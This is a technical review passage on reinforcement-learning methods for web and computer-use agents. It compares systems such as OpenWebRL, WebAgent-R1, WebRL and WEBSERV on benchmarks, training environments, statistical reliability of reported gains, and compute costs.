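OpenWebRL's agent receives only the latest screenshot, but it keeps all its earlier reasoning and short messages about what each action did. If it scrolls at the bottom of a page, for example, it gets a message that the position didn't change. The browser generates these messages by comparing the page before and after the action.

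The team changed one part of the input at a time and trained each version with a limit of 15 steps:

| Agent's input | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) | DeepShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Last two screenshots | 68.2 | 65.3 | 59.3 |
| Without messages about actions | 64.9 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| Without earlier reasoning | 55.5 | 41.3 | 54.7 |

A second screenshot didn't clearly help, and it raised training compute from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. The messages helped on all three benchmarks, probably because a screenshot often doesn't show whether a click had any effect.

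An agent that couldn't see its earlier reasoning scored 41.3% on Online-Mind2Web after reinforcement learning, while the default version scored 47.0% after the warm start alone. The reasoning is the agent's only record of what earlier pages contained and what it planned to do. But the drop probably overstates the reasoning's value as memory. All the versions started from the same model, which was warm-started with its earlier reasoning in view, so this agent also had to adapt to unfamiliar input. An agent warm-started without its earlier reasoning too might score higher than 41.3%.

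Training also made the agent's outputs longer, mainly at certain steps, such as those where it worked out why a website was blocking it. Outputs at those steps grew from an average of 273 tokens to 440, while outputs at steps with none of the reasoning patterns the team tracked grew only from 282 to 325. The team identified the patterns by searching for typical phrases, so the categories are rough.

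### Starting without imitation

OpenWebRL's model improved without a warm start, whereas WebAgent-R1's got slightly worse. Still, OpenWebRL's model stayed about 10 points behind its warm-started counterpart on Online-Mind2Web throughout training, although both eventually earned similar training rewards. On the hardest tasks, it gained only 2.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the warm-started model.

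The simplest explanation is the initial success rate. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B completed 6.1% of WebArena-Lite, while Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking completed 32.0% of Online-Mind2Web. If every task had a 32% chance of success, 15% of OpenWebRL's groups of five attempts would contain no success, compared with 73% if the chance were 6%. The success rate on OpenWebRL's hard tasks was presumably closer to 6%, which would explain why the agent learned so little from them.

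The penalty for bad formatting may have helped too. Suppose five attempts all fail, one of them because of repeated format errors. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1, so the four well-formed failures get an advantage of 0.5 and the malformed one gets −2. The agent learns to write valid actions before it has ever completed the task. In WebAgent-R1, both kinds of failure earned 0, so the agent couldn't learn to stop writing incomplete actions from a group without a success. The penalty also reinforces everything else in the four well-formed failures, a side effect that Liu and colleagues guard against. Dynamic sampling doesn't remove a group like the one in this example, since its rewards differ.

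The two experiments also differ in their websites, models and number of attempts, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. Vattikonda and colleagues provide a better test, because they trained the same model on an easier and a harder benchmark. Their student, Llama-3.1-8B, learned from a 70-billion-parameter teacher by behaviour cloning, from its own attempts by GRPO, or from both in turn:

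| Success on new versions of practised tasks (%) | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| GRPO alone | 43.5 | 8.0 |
| Behaviour cloning alone | 55.2 | 28.4 |
| Behaviour cloning, then GRPO | 67.2 | 35.4 |

GRPO alone helped where the model already succeeded 30% of the time, but not where it succeeded 8% of the time. However, it raised success from 4.2% to 11.5% on kinds of WorkArena task that the agents had not practised, so a low initial success rate doesn't always prevent learning. Even after both a warm start and GRPO, the agent never completed 14 of the 33 kinds of WorkArena task.

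### Can there be too much imitation?

A better warm start doesn't always lead to a better final agent. *OpenWebRL* compared four starting points: no imitation, one epoch of imitation on about 400 trajectories, three epochs on the same trajectories, and three epochs on 1,900. The agent trained on 1,900 trajectories started relatively strong but soon stopped improving, and it finished below the one trained for three epochs on the smaller set. The larger set was also less carefully selected, so data quality may have mattered more than quantity.

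Vattikonda and colleagues varied only the length of the warm start, by switching to GRPO at different points in the same behaviour-cloning run. Switching early, though not immediately, worked best. On MiniWoB++, an agent that switched early matched the best result of pure behaviour cloning with about 55% of the computation. Across the 1,370 configurations they tried, the best settings depended on how much behaviour cloning had come first, so a poor result after a long warm start may partly reflect unsuitable settings.

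Too much imitation could do harm under GRPO because the agent learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. Imitation makes the agent's choices more predictable, which helps at first because most of those choices are better. But if the attempts become nearly identical, they tend to all succeed or all fail, and then the advantages are zero.

*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested when GRPO can improve an agent that has already learned by imitation. The researchers used a 4-billion-parameter agent on MiniWoB and compared two ways of choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling picks one at random, weighted by probability. GRPO trains on sampled attempts, but they tested the agent with greedy decoding.

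On 11 tasks, the agent completed 49.1% of test attempts with greedy decoding but only 32% to 38% with sampling. None of 18 GRPO runs produced a clear improvement. A learning rate of $10^{-5}$ reduced success to 33.3%, and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ reduced it to zero in runs without a KL constraint. Gan and colleagues then chose ten tasks where sampling worked better than greedy decoding, and GRPO raised success on those from 20% to 42%.

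They conclude that developers should compare sampled and greedy success before starting reinforcement learning. The check takes little compute, but a poor result may not mean that GRPO would achieve nothing. If training raised sampled success from 35% to 49%, the agent would become more reliable when sampling, but a greedy test wouldn't detect the improvement. With only 55 test attempts, the experiment could also have missed a gain of several percentage points.

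OpenWebRL's agent also improved in tests with greedy decoding, so its gains don't come only from more reliable sampling. With four sampled attempts per task, the trained agent completed more than 90% of the tasks at least once, and it outperformed the warm-started model at every number of attempts from one to four. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have increased the number of tasks the agent can solve at all, although the warm-started model might catch up given many more attempts.

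## Where do agents practise, and what does that cost?

OpenWebRL's agents practised on live websites, while WebAgent-R1's practised on self-hosted copies. Other agents use virtual desktops and phones, mock applications written for training, or learned simulators, in which a model predicts the page that follows each action.

| Environment | Realism | Resetting | Main cost in time | Usual check on success | Possible harm |
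|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live websites | Complete, including pop-ups and blocking | Usually impossible | Network delays | A judge model | Real orders, posts and form submissions |
| Self-hosted copies | Real software with fixed content | Restart from a saved copy | Starting the servers | A script that reads the site's data | Little, if the copy has no internet access |
| Virtual desktops and phones | Real software, usually in one version | Restore a saved machine | Starting and running a whole machine | A script that inspects files and settings | Little, on the same condition |
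| Mock applications | Simplified | Built in | Writing and testing them | A script written with the task | Little |
| Learned simulators | Limited to what the model has learned | Start again from any page | Model calls at every step | A model | Little |

Even a virtual desktop with real software can differ from the machines people use. In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on newer and older versions of the LibreOffice programs, on Windows instead of Ubuntu, and at a lower screen resolution. These changes cut success rates by up to 51% in relative terms. Further training in the changed environment, on tasks a model generated there, recovered much of the loss.

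### Side effects on live websites

Training on live websites is riskier than ordinary use because the agent tries varied actions thousands of times and often gets them wrong early on. A reward for completing the task also gives it no reason to avoid damage along the way. Terms of service are another obstacle. *WEBSERV*, from Northeastern University and Amazon, includes no large experiments on commercial websites because company legal constraints ruled them out.

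### Keeping attempts apart

Self-hosted copies of websites protect outsiders, but agents that share a copy can still disturb each other. Suppose eight agents all try to create a GitLab project with the same name. The first succeeds, and the other seven fail because the name is taken. GRPO then rewards the first attempt and penalises the others, even if all eight took the same actions. WebAgent-R1 gave each browser its own cookies, which separates the logins but not the data on the server.

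The obvious remedy is to give each attempt its own server, but this takes a lot of storage with Docker, the usual software for packaging such servers. Each running copy of WebArena's shop needs 6.78 GiB. When an agent changes one record in a large database file, Docker copies the entire file. *WEBSERV* uses a different container system, Incus, which copies only the changed disk blocks, and the shops share the rest.

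With this method, a shop needs 28 MiB of storage and starts in 1.8 seconds instead of 9. Two hundred shops take up about 5.5 GiB, compared with 1.3 TiB under Docker. Each shop still uses about 1.7 GiB of memory because it runs its own software.

WEBSERV also changes when the agent gets its next observation. Many environments wait a fixed time after each action, so the agent may receive a page that is still loading. WEBSERV instead waits until the page has had no active network requests for a short period, such as half a second. It also marks which elements are clickable. GPT-4o completed 43.3% of the GitLab tasks with this interface, compared with 10.0% in the original WebArena, so a better environment can raise scores without any training.

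The team then trained Qwen3-4B with up to 512 attempts in parallel. Four machines ran the websites, and 64 H200 GPUs ran and trained the model. Each round of 200 attempts took about 12 minutes, so the 99 rounds took roughly 20 hours, or 1,270 GPU hours.

On 110 WebArena-Lite tasks, the model's success rate rose from 24.5% to 54.1% after imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and to 57.3% after reinforcement learning. That last gain is three or four tasks, which could be chance. The team didn't train another agent on a shared server for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much interference harms training.

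### Sharing the software but not the data

Running a separate copy of the same shop software for each of 200 agents wastes memory. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) runs the software once and gives each attempt its own database branch, files, login sessions and caches. Every request carries a label that directs it to the right data. A reset replaces only the data, while the software keeps running.

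They measured the costs with eight environments running at once:

| | WebArena, Docker | WebArena, CUA-Sandbox | OSWorld, Docker | OSWorld, CUA-Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (seconds) | 68.9 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Whole batch (seconds) | 69.2 | 31.1 | 27.5 | 8.9 |
| Memory per environment (MiB) | 2,103 | 464 | 2,654 | 837 |
| Added storage per environment (MiB) | 6,757 | 13 | 63 | 29 |

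The batches ran 2.2 times as fast on WebArena and 3.1 times as fast on OSWorld. The headline figure of 6.2 times comes from VisualWebArena, a related benchmark with image-based tasks, but the paper's detailed measurements show only about 4.3 times there.

The speed-up would be smaller in a real training run. With Docker, preparation took almost all of the 69.2 seconds on WebArena, so the timed batches contained hardly any interaction. If each attempt also needed five minutes of model output and page loading, the speed-up would fall from 2.2 times to about 1.1. The memory savings don't shrink like this as attempts get longer, and they let developers run more environments on each machine.

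Sharing software is safe only if developers identify everything an attempt can change. If they overlook a cache, one agent's search results could reach another agent. Resets can also mix old and new data, because an old request may still be running when the new data arrives. When Yan and colleagues switched to the new data immediately, this happened in all 100 stress tests. They saw no mixing when they first paused new requests and let the old ones finish.

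To test whether the cheaper environment changes what an agent learns, researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B once in Docker and once in CUA-Sandbox, with the same number of tasks and attempts. After imitation and reinforcement learning, the model trained in Docker completed 25.5% of OSWorld tasks and the one trained in CUA-Sandbox completed 26.0%. On WebArena, they scored 12.9% and 13.1%, respectively.

The tests without training are harder to interpret. CUA-Sandbox gave higher average scores than Docker in all twelve comparisons, although the same software should give about the same scores. Muse-Glimmer-30B, for example, reached 34.4% on OSWorld instead of 24.4%. Technical errors may have lowered the Docker scores, since the evaluation counted unresolved errors as failures.

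### Tasks that come with a check

Environments are of little use for training without tasks whose outcome a program can check. *CUA-Gym* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, uses coding agents to produce each task's instruction, starting state and reward function together. For a task like listing Jennifer White's cancelled orders, a coding agent would fill a shop with suitable orders, then write the instruction and a program that checks the result.

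A reward function may accept only the solution its author had in mind. For instance, it might require one exact web address and reject an agent that reached the same list by another route. To prevent this, CUA-Gym has a generator and a discriminator work against each other and restricts the information they share, so the reward function has to follow from the meaning of the task and cannot be reverse-engineered from a solution.

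The dataset contains 32,122 verified tasks in 110 environments, 16 of them desktop applications and 94 mock web applications. Many tasks can share one mock application, so adding a task doesn't require building a new website. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) also uses synthetic applications. They share an interface for loading a task's starting data, inspecting the result and keeping simultaneous attempts separate.

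Wang and colleagues trained two models on these tasks with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole outputs instead of single tokens. The models reached 62.1% and 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified. Models whose practice includes many mock websites can evidently do well on real desktop software, though the scores also depend on the models' earlier training.

### Learned simulators, in training and at run time

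A learned simulator can replace the environment during training. The agent proposes a click, a model generates the next page, and the attempt continues without any real software. DreamGym, a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, trains agents on experience generated this way. WebWorld (2026) is a large simulator for web agents.

Yan and colleagues object that such simulators omit hidden state and real side effects. A simulated shop might confirm an order and then leave it out of the order history. Small errors also accumulate. If a simulator gets each page right 95% of the time, only about 60% of ten-step attempts contain no wrong page. However, Yan and colleagues sell the opposite approach, and they didn't train an agent in a simulator to measure how much these flaws reduce its performance.

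A simulator, usually called a world model, can also help a trained agent at run time. Before each action, the agent proposes several options, the simulator predicts the result of each, and a judge picks the best. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 360 OSWorld tasks in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*. They gave some agents a tutorial for each task, either taken from the web or written by a model with web search.

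In place of a perfect simulator, they saved the state of the virtual machine, tried each option for up to three steps, recorded the real screenshots, and went back. They also tested a simulator that describes the next screens in words. With Qwen3-VL-32B as both agent and judge, and up to 50 steps per task, the results were:

| What the judge receives about the future | Success without tutorials (%) | Success with tutorials (%) |
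|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 | 57.4 |
| Predicted descriptions, two steps ahead | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| Real screenshots, two steps ahead | 50.6 | 57.7 |

(The agent in the middle row of the first column used a simulator called R-WoM without its tutorials.)

The tutorials alone added ten points. Once the agent had them, even real screenshots of future states made almost no difference, and predicted descriptions seemed to make the agent perform worse. Without tutorials, real screenshots helped by about three points. In failed attempts, the most common problem was that the agent couldn't tell whether the task was complete. Better predictions wouldn't fix that, but a judge trained to compare possible futures might. Nguyen and colleagues tested only untrained judges from one family of models.

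Their result provides little evidence about simulators for training. A simulator's value for training depends on how closely it matches the real software, and a perfect one would be just as good a place to practise. At run time, the agent must also be able to use the simulator's predictions, which these agents failed to do.

### Slow attempts and old data

Suppose eight agents attempt a task in parallel, and seven finish in two minutes while one takes ten. If training waits for all eight, the environments are in use for only 24 of a possible 80 minutes. *Asynchronous* training, which DistRL uses for phone agents, avoids this idle time by updating the model while some attempts are still running. The slow attempts then come from an outdated model, so the data is slightly off-policy. Systems described by their developers as on-policy or online often learn partly from such data.

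The clipped update can tolerate some of this, but it doesn't remove all old data. If other updates have raised a token's probability from 50% to 65% and its attempt then fails, the update still penalises the token, with a weight of 1.3, the ratio of the two probabilities. This weight corrects for the change in the token's probability, but not for how seldom the new policy may reach the same page.

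Three systems for desktop agents handle the problem differently:

| System | Algorithm | Treatment of slow attempts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComputerRL | Step-level GRPO, alternating with imitation | A small replay buffer and a fresh copy of the model after each update | 48.9% on OSWorld |
| UI-TARS-2 | PPO with a critic trained in advance | Updates start when enough attempts have finished; the rest continue | 47.5% on OSWorld |
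| EvoCUA-1.5 | STEPO, a step-level method | A limit on how stale the data may be | 63.2% on OSWorld-Verified |

The last score comes from the revised benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects attempts and trains the model on separate hardware, so neither process has to wait for the other. A small buffer keeps very old attempts out of training. The agent can call purpose-built functions in the applications as well as click, which shortens some tasks.

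Their version of GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group instead of over the attempts. Suppose a group contains a 5-step success with a reward of 1 and a 15-step failure with a reward of 0. Ordinary GRPO gives each successful step an advantage of 1 and each failed step −1, so if every step counts equally, the failure has three times as much influence. With step-level averages, the mean reward is 0.25 and the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. These add up to 8.7 over the five successful steps and −8.7 over the fifteen failed ones, so the two attempts have equal influence.

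After several hundred updates, the agent stopped improving and its choices became less varied. Allowing larger increases in probability slowed that loss of variety but also slowed learning. Lai and colleagues therefore paused reinforcement learning and fine-tuned the agent on successes from all its earlier versions, chosen at random for each task, which is filtered behaviour cloning on old data. The agent's success rate stayed about the same, but its actions became more varied, and a second round of reinforcement learning improved it further. Lai and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with a 66% relative gain, which implies a score of about 29% beforehand.

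ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of several thousand virtual machines. Training begins as soon as finished attempts fill a batch, and unfinished ones stay in the pool for later updates. Short attempts finish first, so early batches may contain too few long tasks.

UI-TARS-2 uses PPO, which needs a critic. It calculates the advantage of each token from the changes in the critic's estimates over the tokens that follow:

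$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the final outcome minus the current value. With $\lambda = 0$, it includes only the next change in value. UI-TARS-2 sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for a sequence of $l$ tokens. For 10,000 tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.998, and the weight of later changes falls to about a third after 500 tokens. The sum therefore covers roughly the next 5% of the sequence and uses the critic's estimate for the rest.

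That makes a bad critic very harmful. In early experiments, the critic's estimates often fell when rewards rose. The team solved this by first training the critic alone, on attempts by a fixed policy. In the team's preliminary comparison, training rewards were higher and steadier with PPO than with GRPO.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Most of its practice tasks were in browsers, so some of the skill seems to carry over to desktop and phone tasks. The OSWorld gain is about 17 tasks out of 369, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

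*EvoCUA-1.5* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) added online training to a system that had learned mostly from stored attempts. The earlier *EvoCUA* scored 56.7%. The new algorithm, Step-Level Policy Optimization (STEPO), also splits attempts into single steps while preserving the balance between whole attempts. The agent practises on a changing mixture of tasks it can currently learn from, replayed successes on hard tasks, and a controlled number of impossible tasks, presumably so that it learns to recognise them. The replayed successes are another source of old data, so a limit on staleness doesn't make the whole method on-policy.

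### One agent, several kinds of training

Large projects now combine most of the methods that smaller experiments compare. Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages, starting from Qwen3-VL models:

1. Supervised training on 10 billion tokens from more than 30 datasets teaches the model to understand interfaces and choose actions.
2. Offline reinforcement learning rewards single actions that match recordings. Separate models specialise in locating elements, using websites and using phones.
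3. Online reinforcement learning with GRPO has the web and phone agents attempt whole tasks, with hundreds to thousands of devices running at once.
4. A merging procedure combines the parameters of the specialised models into one.

The second stage shows why the third is necessary. As offline training continued, the share of single steps that matched the recordings kept rising, but the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell, on both phones and websites, perhaps because the agents became worse at handling unfamiliar screens.

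The online stage rewards completion and favours short attempts. If the shortest success in a group took $T_{\min}$ steps, a success with $T$ steps earns

$$R = R_{\text{comp}}\;\eta^{(T-T_{\min})/T_{\min}}$$

minus a penalty for each action the system can't parse. With $\eta = 0.8$, for example, an agent that takes twice as many steps as necessary earns 80% of the full reward. A KL constraint preserves basic skills such as clicking and swiping. Whenever the agent clearly improves on a validation set, the reference policy moves part of the way towards it, so the constraint doesn't hold the agent back indefinitely.

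Merging works because the specialised models all started from the same model. The team's method keeps only the largest changes to each model's parameters and drops those that conflict in direction. For the 30-billion-parameter version, success on AndroidWorld rose from 75.5% to 77.6%, while accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating elements, fell from 71.0% to 69.6%. Simple averaging lowered both scores by more than two points.

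UI-TARS-2 also merges specialised agents, and it repeats its training stages. Attempts that pass a quality check become examples for the next round of fine-tuning, while the others go into an earlier, broader stage of training. Each new round of reinforcement learning therefore starts from a model trained on the successful attempts from the previous round.

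## Do on-policy methods beat the offline-to-online ones?

The main argument for on-policy training is that the data matches the current agent. An older version of the agent makes different mistakes on different pages, so a method that reuses its attempts needs extra components to select the ones that still help. Wei and colleagues make the point about extra components in a table that lists WebAgent-R1 as having no replay buffer and as "self-sufficient", meaning that it needs no outside training signal. The same table lists DigiRL as self-sufficient, although Gemini supplied its rewards. Whether a method needs a judge model depends mostly on the websites. WebArena comes with its own checks, while OpenWebRL trains on-policy on live sites and uses a judge model.

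The argument for reusing old attempts is that collecting new ones is slow. Bai and colleagues collected 3.55 attempts per minute. At that speed, the million or so attempts that they attribute to earlier on-policy work would take more than six months to collect.

A rough calculation shows when reuse pays. Let $e$ be the cost of making an attempt and $u$ the cost of training on it once. A new attempt then costs $e+u$, and another pass over an old one costs only $u$. If the extra pass teaches the agent a fraction $v$ of what a new attempt would, reuse is better value when

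$$v > \frac{u}{e+u}$$

If making an attempt takes ten times as long as training on it, reusing an old attempt is worthwhile if it improves the agent at least 9% as much as a new one would. If the two take equally long, the threshold rises to 50%. Faster environments therefore weaken the case for reuse. *WEBSERV* completed 200 attempts and trained on them in about 12 minutes, nearly five times DigiRL's collection speed.

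Old data can also hurt performance. A third pass over each batch eventually lowered OpenWebRL's test success, even though the data was only a few updates old.

### 44.8% against 42.4%

The best-known comparison is on WebArena-Lite with Llama-3.1-8B, where WebAgent-R1 scored 44.8% and WebRL 42.4%. On 165 tasks, that is 74 successes against 70. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.448\times 0.552}{165}+\frac{0.424\times 0.576}{165}} \approx 0.055$$

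or 5.5 percentage points, more than twice the lead. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 points in WebRL's favour to 13 points in WebAgent-R1's.

This formula treats the two results as independent. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise, but it couldn't make the difference statistically significant. At best for WebAgent-R1, it completed all 70 of the tasks WebRL completed and four more. If the agents were equally good, all four tasks on which they differed would favour the same agent $2\times(1/2)^4 = 12.5\%$ of the time. The actual results are less favourable to WebAgent-R1, because WebRL completed 12 of the 19 forum tasks and WebAgent-R1 only nine.

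Scores also vary with training. When Qi and colleagues reworded the prompt that generates WebRL's tasks, the final score ranged from 40.6% to 43.6%, and this 3-point difference is larger than the gap between the two methods.

The WebRL score in this comparison isn't a new measurement either. Wei and colleagues report the higher of their own rerun and the published result, and for Llama-3.1-8B, all five trained baselines match the WebRL paper's table on every website. In that paper, every map score for the Llama and GLM-4-9B models is a multiple of one thirtieth (36.7% is 11 out of 30). The map scores from WebAgent-R1's own runs are multiples of one twenty-sixth (23.1% is 6 out of 26), but the Llama baselines beside them are multiples of one thirtieth, which confirms that they came from the WebRL paper. The two teams therefore either sorted the tasks by website differently or used slightly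 different tests.

The larger problem is that Wei and colleagues began on-policy training of Llama-3.1-8B from WebRL's "publicly released checkpoint", which they chose to make the comparison fair. Qi and colleagues' code page offers only finished WebRL agents for download, along with a script for training the behaviour-cloned model. The released agent scores 42.4%, according to its model card, Zhipu AI's *WebRL-Llama-3.1-8B*, so WebAgent-R1's Llama agent very probably started at that score. If so, the four extra tasks are what on-policy training added to WebRL, and the comparison doesn't test one method against the other.

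The two training runs also differed in other ways:

| | WebRL | WebAgent-R1 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B after behaviour cloning | Probably the finished WebRL agent |
| Practice tasks | 4,000 written by GPT-4o | 647 from WebArena |
| Reward | A trained judge, about 80% accurate | WebArena's own checks |
| Output at each step | A comment and one action | A marked reasoning section and one action |
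| Old attempts | Replays selected successes | None |

Several of these differences probably favour WebAgent-R1. Its training tasks come from the same collection as the test tasks, and the same kind of check scores both. The prompt also affects scores, since asking for a reasoning section raised untrained Llama-3.1-8B from 4.8% to 8.5% and OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.9% to 36.9%. Allowing more steps at test time helped agents that were prompted, trained by imitation or trained by reinforcement learning, so a different step limit could also shift the scores. However, WebAgent-R1's attempts shared a web server, and interference between them may have hurt its performance.

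The Qwen2.5-3B run gives a cleaner comparison because it started from behaviour cloning. On-policy training raised that model's score from 20.0% to 33.9%, a gain of 13.9 points. WebRL started from similar scores and gained 21.8 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 20.6 with GLM-4-9B. Those models are about three times as large, so the smaller gain with Qwen2.5-3B doesn't show that on-policy training is worse. No WebRL run used Qwen2.5-3B, and no on-policy run with a larger model clearly started from the same point as WebRL.

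### How much practice did WebRL's baselines get?

The WebRL paper's own table compares amounts of data as well as algorithms. If the agent attempted each task once per round, the methods had the following practice with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | New attempts | Different tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered behaviour cloning | 500 | 500 | 23.0 |
| AWR | 500 | 500 | 28.5 |
| DigiRL | 4,000 | 500 | 30.3 |
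| WebRL | 4,000 | 4,000 | 42.4 |

Filtered behaviour cloning and AWR had the same data, so their scores are comparable, but WebRL had eight times as much. A fairer comparison uses WebRL after its first phase, when it had seen the same 500 new attempts. That agent scored 31.5% with the standard selection in the test of which old actions to replay. It led AWR by 3 points instead of 14, and filtered behaviour cloning by 8.5 points instead of 19. Even this comparison may favour WebRL, because it also trained on replayed successes.

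DigiRL was given as many attempts as WebRL but repeated the same tasks. Qi and colleagues also adapted DigiRL from phone screenshots to web pages and changed some of its settings, and its original developers might have tuned it differently.

The experiments that removed parts of WebRL contain a better test of reuse. In the conference version of the paper, the run without the KL-constrained update uses an ordinary policy gradient with a learned baseline, so it learns from failures as well as successes. This gives four combinations with the same starting model, task generator and judge:

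| Update | Without replay (%) | With replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 20.0 | 32.7 |
| KL-constrained update | 24.8 | 42.4 |

The ordinary policy gradient without replay is close to on-policy training, and it left the agent no better than behaviour cloning had. Replay added 12.7 points to one update and 17.6 to the other. The sampling error is about 5 points, so chance would not easily explain either gain.

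This is the strongest evidence here for using old data, but it applies to a particular training setup. The agent made about 500 attempts per phase and usually only one at each task, so it couldn't compare several attempts at the same task as GRPO does. The update had no clipping, and the replay buffer may have included the original demonstrations. WebAgent-R1 shows with Qwen2.5-3B that on-policy training can work on the same benchmark under other conditions, but it doesn't report how many attempts that took.

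### What did each method cost?

| Method | Model size | New attempts | Verdicts from a judge model | Reported computing | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 1.3B | About 1,500 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, number not stated | Up to 64 phone emulators on 128 processors | Imitation of recorded phone use |
| WebRL | 8B, 9B and 70B | About 4,000 | About 4,000 from its own 8B judge | A training script for several machines | 12,200 labelled samples for the judge |
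| WebAgent-R1 | 3B and 8B | Not stated | None | One machine with eight A100 GPUs | Behaviour cloning for the 3B model; probably all of WebRL's training for the 8B |
| OpenWebRL | 4B | About 54,000 | 43,200 from GPT-4.1, costing about $545 | About 300 B200 GPU hours | About 62,400 attempts by a 235B teacher |

OpenWebRL used over 30 times as many attempts as DigiRL and 13 times as many as WebRL. Collecting 54,000 attempts would take more than ten days at DigiRL's speed and a little over two days at WEBSERV's.

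On-policy training can't explain all of the difference. DigiRL's shopping agent practised three operations on five websites, while OpenWebRL's had about 2,200 tasks on many live sites. A broad set of tasks may need tens of thousands of attempts whatever the algorithm. *WebGym* trained on slightly old data and imitated only successes, but its repeated runs still needed about 24,000 attempts to settle at similar scores.

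OpenWebRL's attempts could also be longer, lasting 15 or 30 steps, whereas DigiRL's General tasks stopped after 10, and one OpenWebRL step can contain several actions. A B200 GPU does more computation in an hour than an A100. OpenWebRL's figures may not all come from the same run, since the paper reports the GPU hours alongside the first 90 rounds of training, and the agent then completed 50 more.

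The preparation column changes the comparison most. Roughly 11,000 of the samples used to train WebRL's judge were attempts by agents, nearly three times the 4,000 attempts in WebRL's eight phases. A developer who already had a good judge could skip collecting them. OpenWebRL selected its 412 warm-start trajectories from about 62,400 attempts by its teacher. Judging those attempts at the same price as the later ones would cost almost $800, more than the judging during reinforcement learning. A fair account of sample efficiency would include these preparatory attempts.

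### A study that counts the computing

Vattikonda and colleagues ran a much better controlled study. They kept the student model, the tasks and the possible actions fixed, and measured how much compute went into imitation and into on-policy training.

The Llama student first imitates its larger teacher, then switches to on-policy training at a point that varies between runs. The researchers counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs) for everything, including the teacher's failed attempts. They repeated the experiment with Qwen models, using a 72-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student.

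Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, so a single run per method could easily make the worse method look better. The team varied ten settings at random over 1,370 runs. To compare the values of a setting, they drew 1,000 random samples of the runs, allowing repeats within each sample, and noted which value the best run in each sample used. They gave rarely tried values more weight. A value that the best run uses in most samples is probably a good choice, unless the random search missed the combinations in which another value would have done better.

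The table gives success rates after behaviour cloning alone and after further on-policy training. The ± figures are standard errors of the gain, calculated from the published errors of the two scores.

| Student and benchmark | New versions of practised tasks (%) | Kinds of task not practised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, MiniWoB++ | 55.2 → 67.2 (+12.0 ± 3.3) | 56.7 → 63.3 (+6.6 ± 3.3) |
| Llama, WorkArena | 28.4 → 35.4 (+7.0 ± 2.9) | 26.4 → 28.8 (+2.4 ± 2.8) |
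| Qwen, MiniWoB++ | 57.0 → 65.0 (+8.0 ± 4.9) | 56.5 → 61.5 (+5.0 ± 4.9) |
| Qwen, WorkArena | 25.0 → 32.5 (+7.5 ± 5.4) | 21.0 → 25.0 (+4.0 ± 5.1) |

On-policy practice helped in all eight comparisons. The average gain was 8.6 points on practised tasks and 4.5 on new kinds of task, each with a standard error of about 2 points. The gain on practised tasks is well established, but the gain on new kinds is only slightly larger than chance could produce. Some of the new tasks were also similar to the practised ones. For example, the WorkArena agents practised ordering a sales laptop and were tested on ordering a developer laptop.

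These errors are probably too small, because they reflect the limited number of test attempts by the best two runs and leave out most of the variation between training runs. The team also picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the training tasks, which slightly raises both methods' scores in the first column.

On MiniWoB++, an early switch used about 6 exaFLOPs of computation instead of 11 (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations). These figures count the models' calculations but not the time spent waiting for pages. That wait is short on MiniWoB++'s simple pages, so the saving could be smaller on slow live websites, where on-policy training has to wait for every new attempt.

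Vattikonda and colleagues trained the Qwen student with online filtered behaviour cloning, in which it imitates its own fresh successful attempts, because they found this more stable than GRPO. It gained about as much on WorkArena as the Llama student did with GRPO, and somewhat less on MiniWoB++. Because the students differ, these results can't isolate the effect of the algorithms, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from fresh attempts and less from the particular update.

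The offline data in this study comes from a teacher, and none of the runs replays the student's own past attempts. The results therefore support training an agent on its own attempts after imitation learning, which DigiRL, WebRL and WebAgent-R1 all do. They don't show whether the agent should discard each batch of attempts after training on it or keep the best ones to replay.

In the search over settings, the probability ratios and clipping that GRPO uses to correct for slightly old data slowed learning in students with little or no warm start, but could stabilise those that had imitated for longer. A curriculum that favoured partly mastered tasks helped students without a warm start and harmed those with one. That curriculum only changed how often students practised existing tasks, whereas WebRL's, which helped after a warm start, also added thousands of new ones.

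### Where do openly trained agents stand?

On OSWorld-Verified, the larger CUA-Gym model reached 72.6% and EvoCUA-1.5 reached 63.2%. On the harder OSWorld 2.0, Yu and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model reached 36.9%. These projects used different starting models and amounts of data, so their scores can't be used to rank the training methods. Measuring the gap to proprietary agents would require testing current releases with the same step limits.

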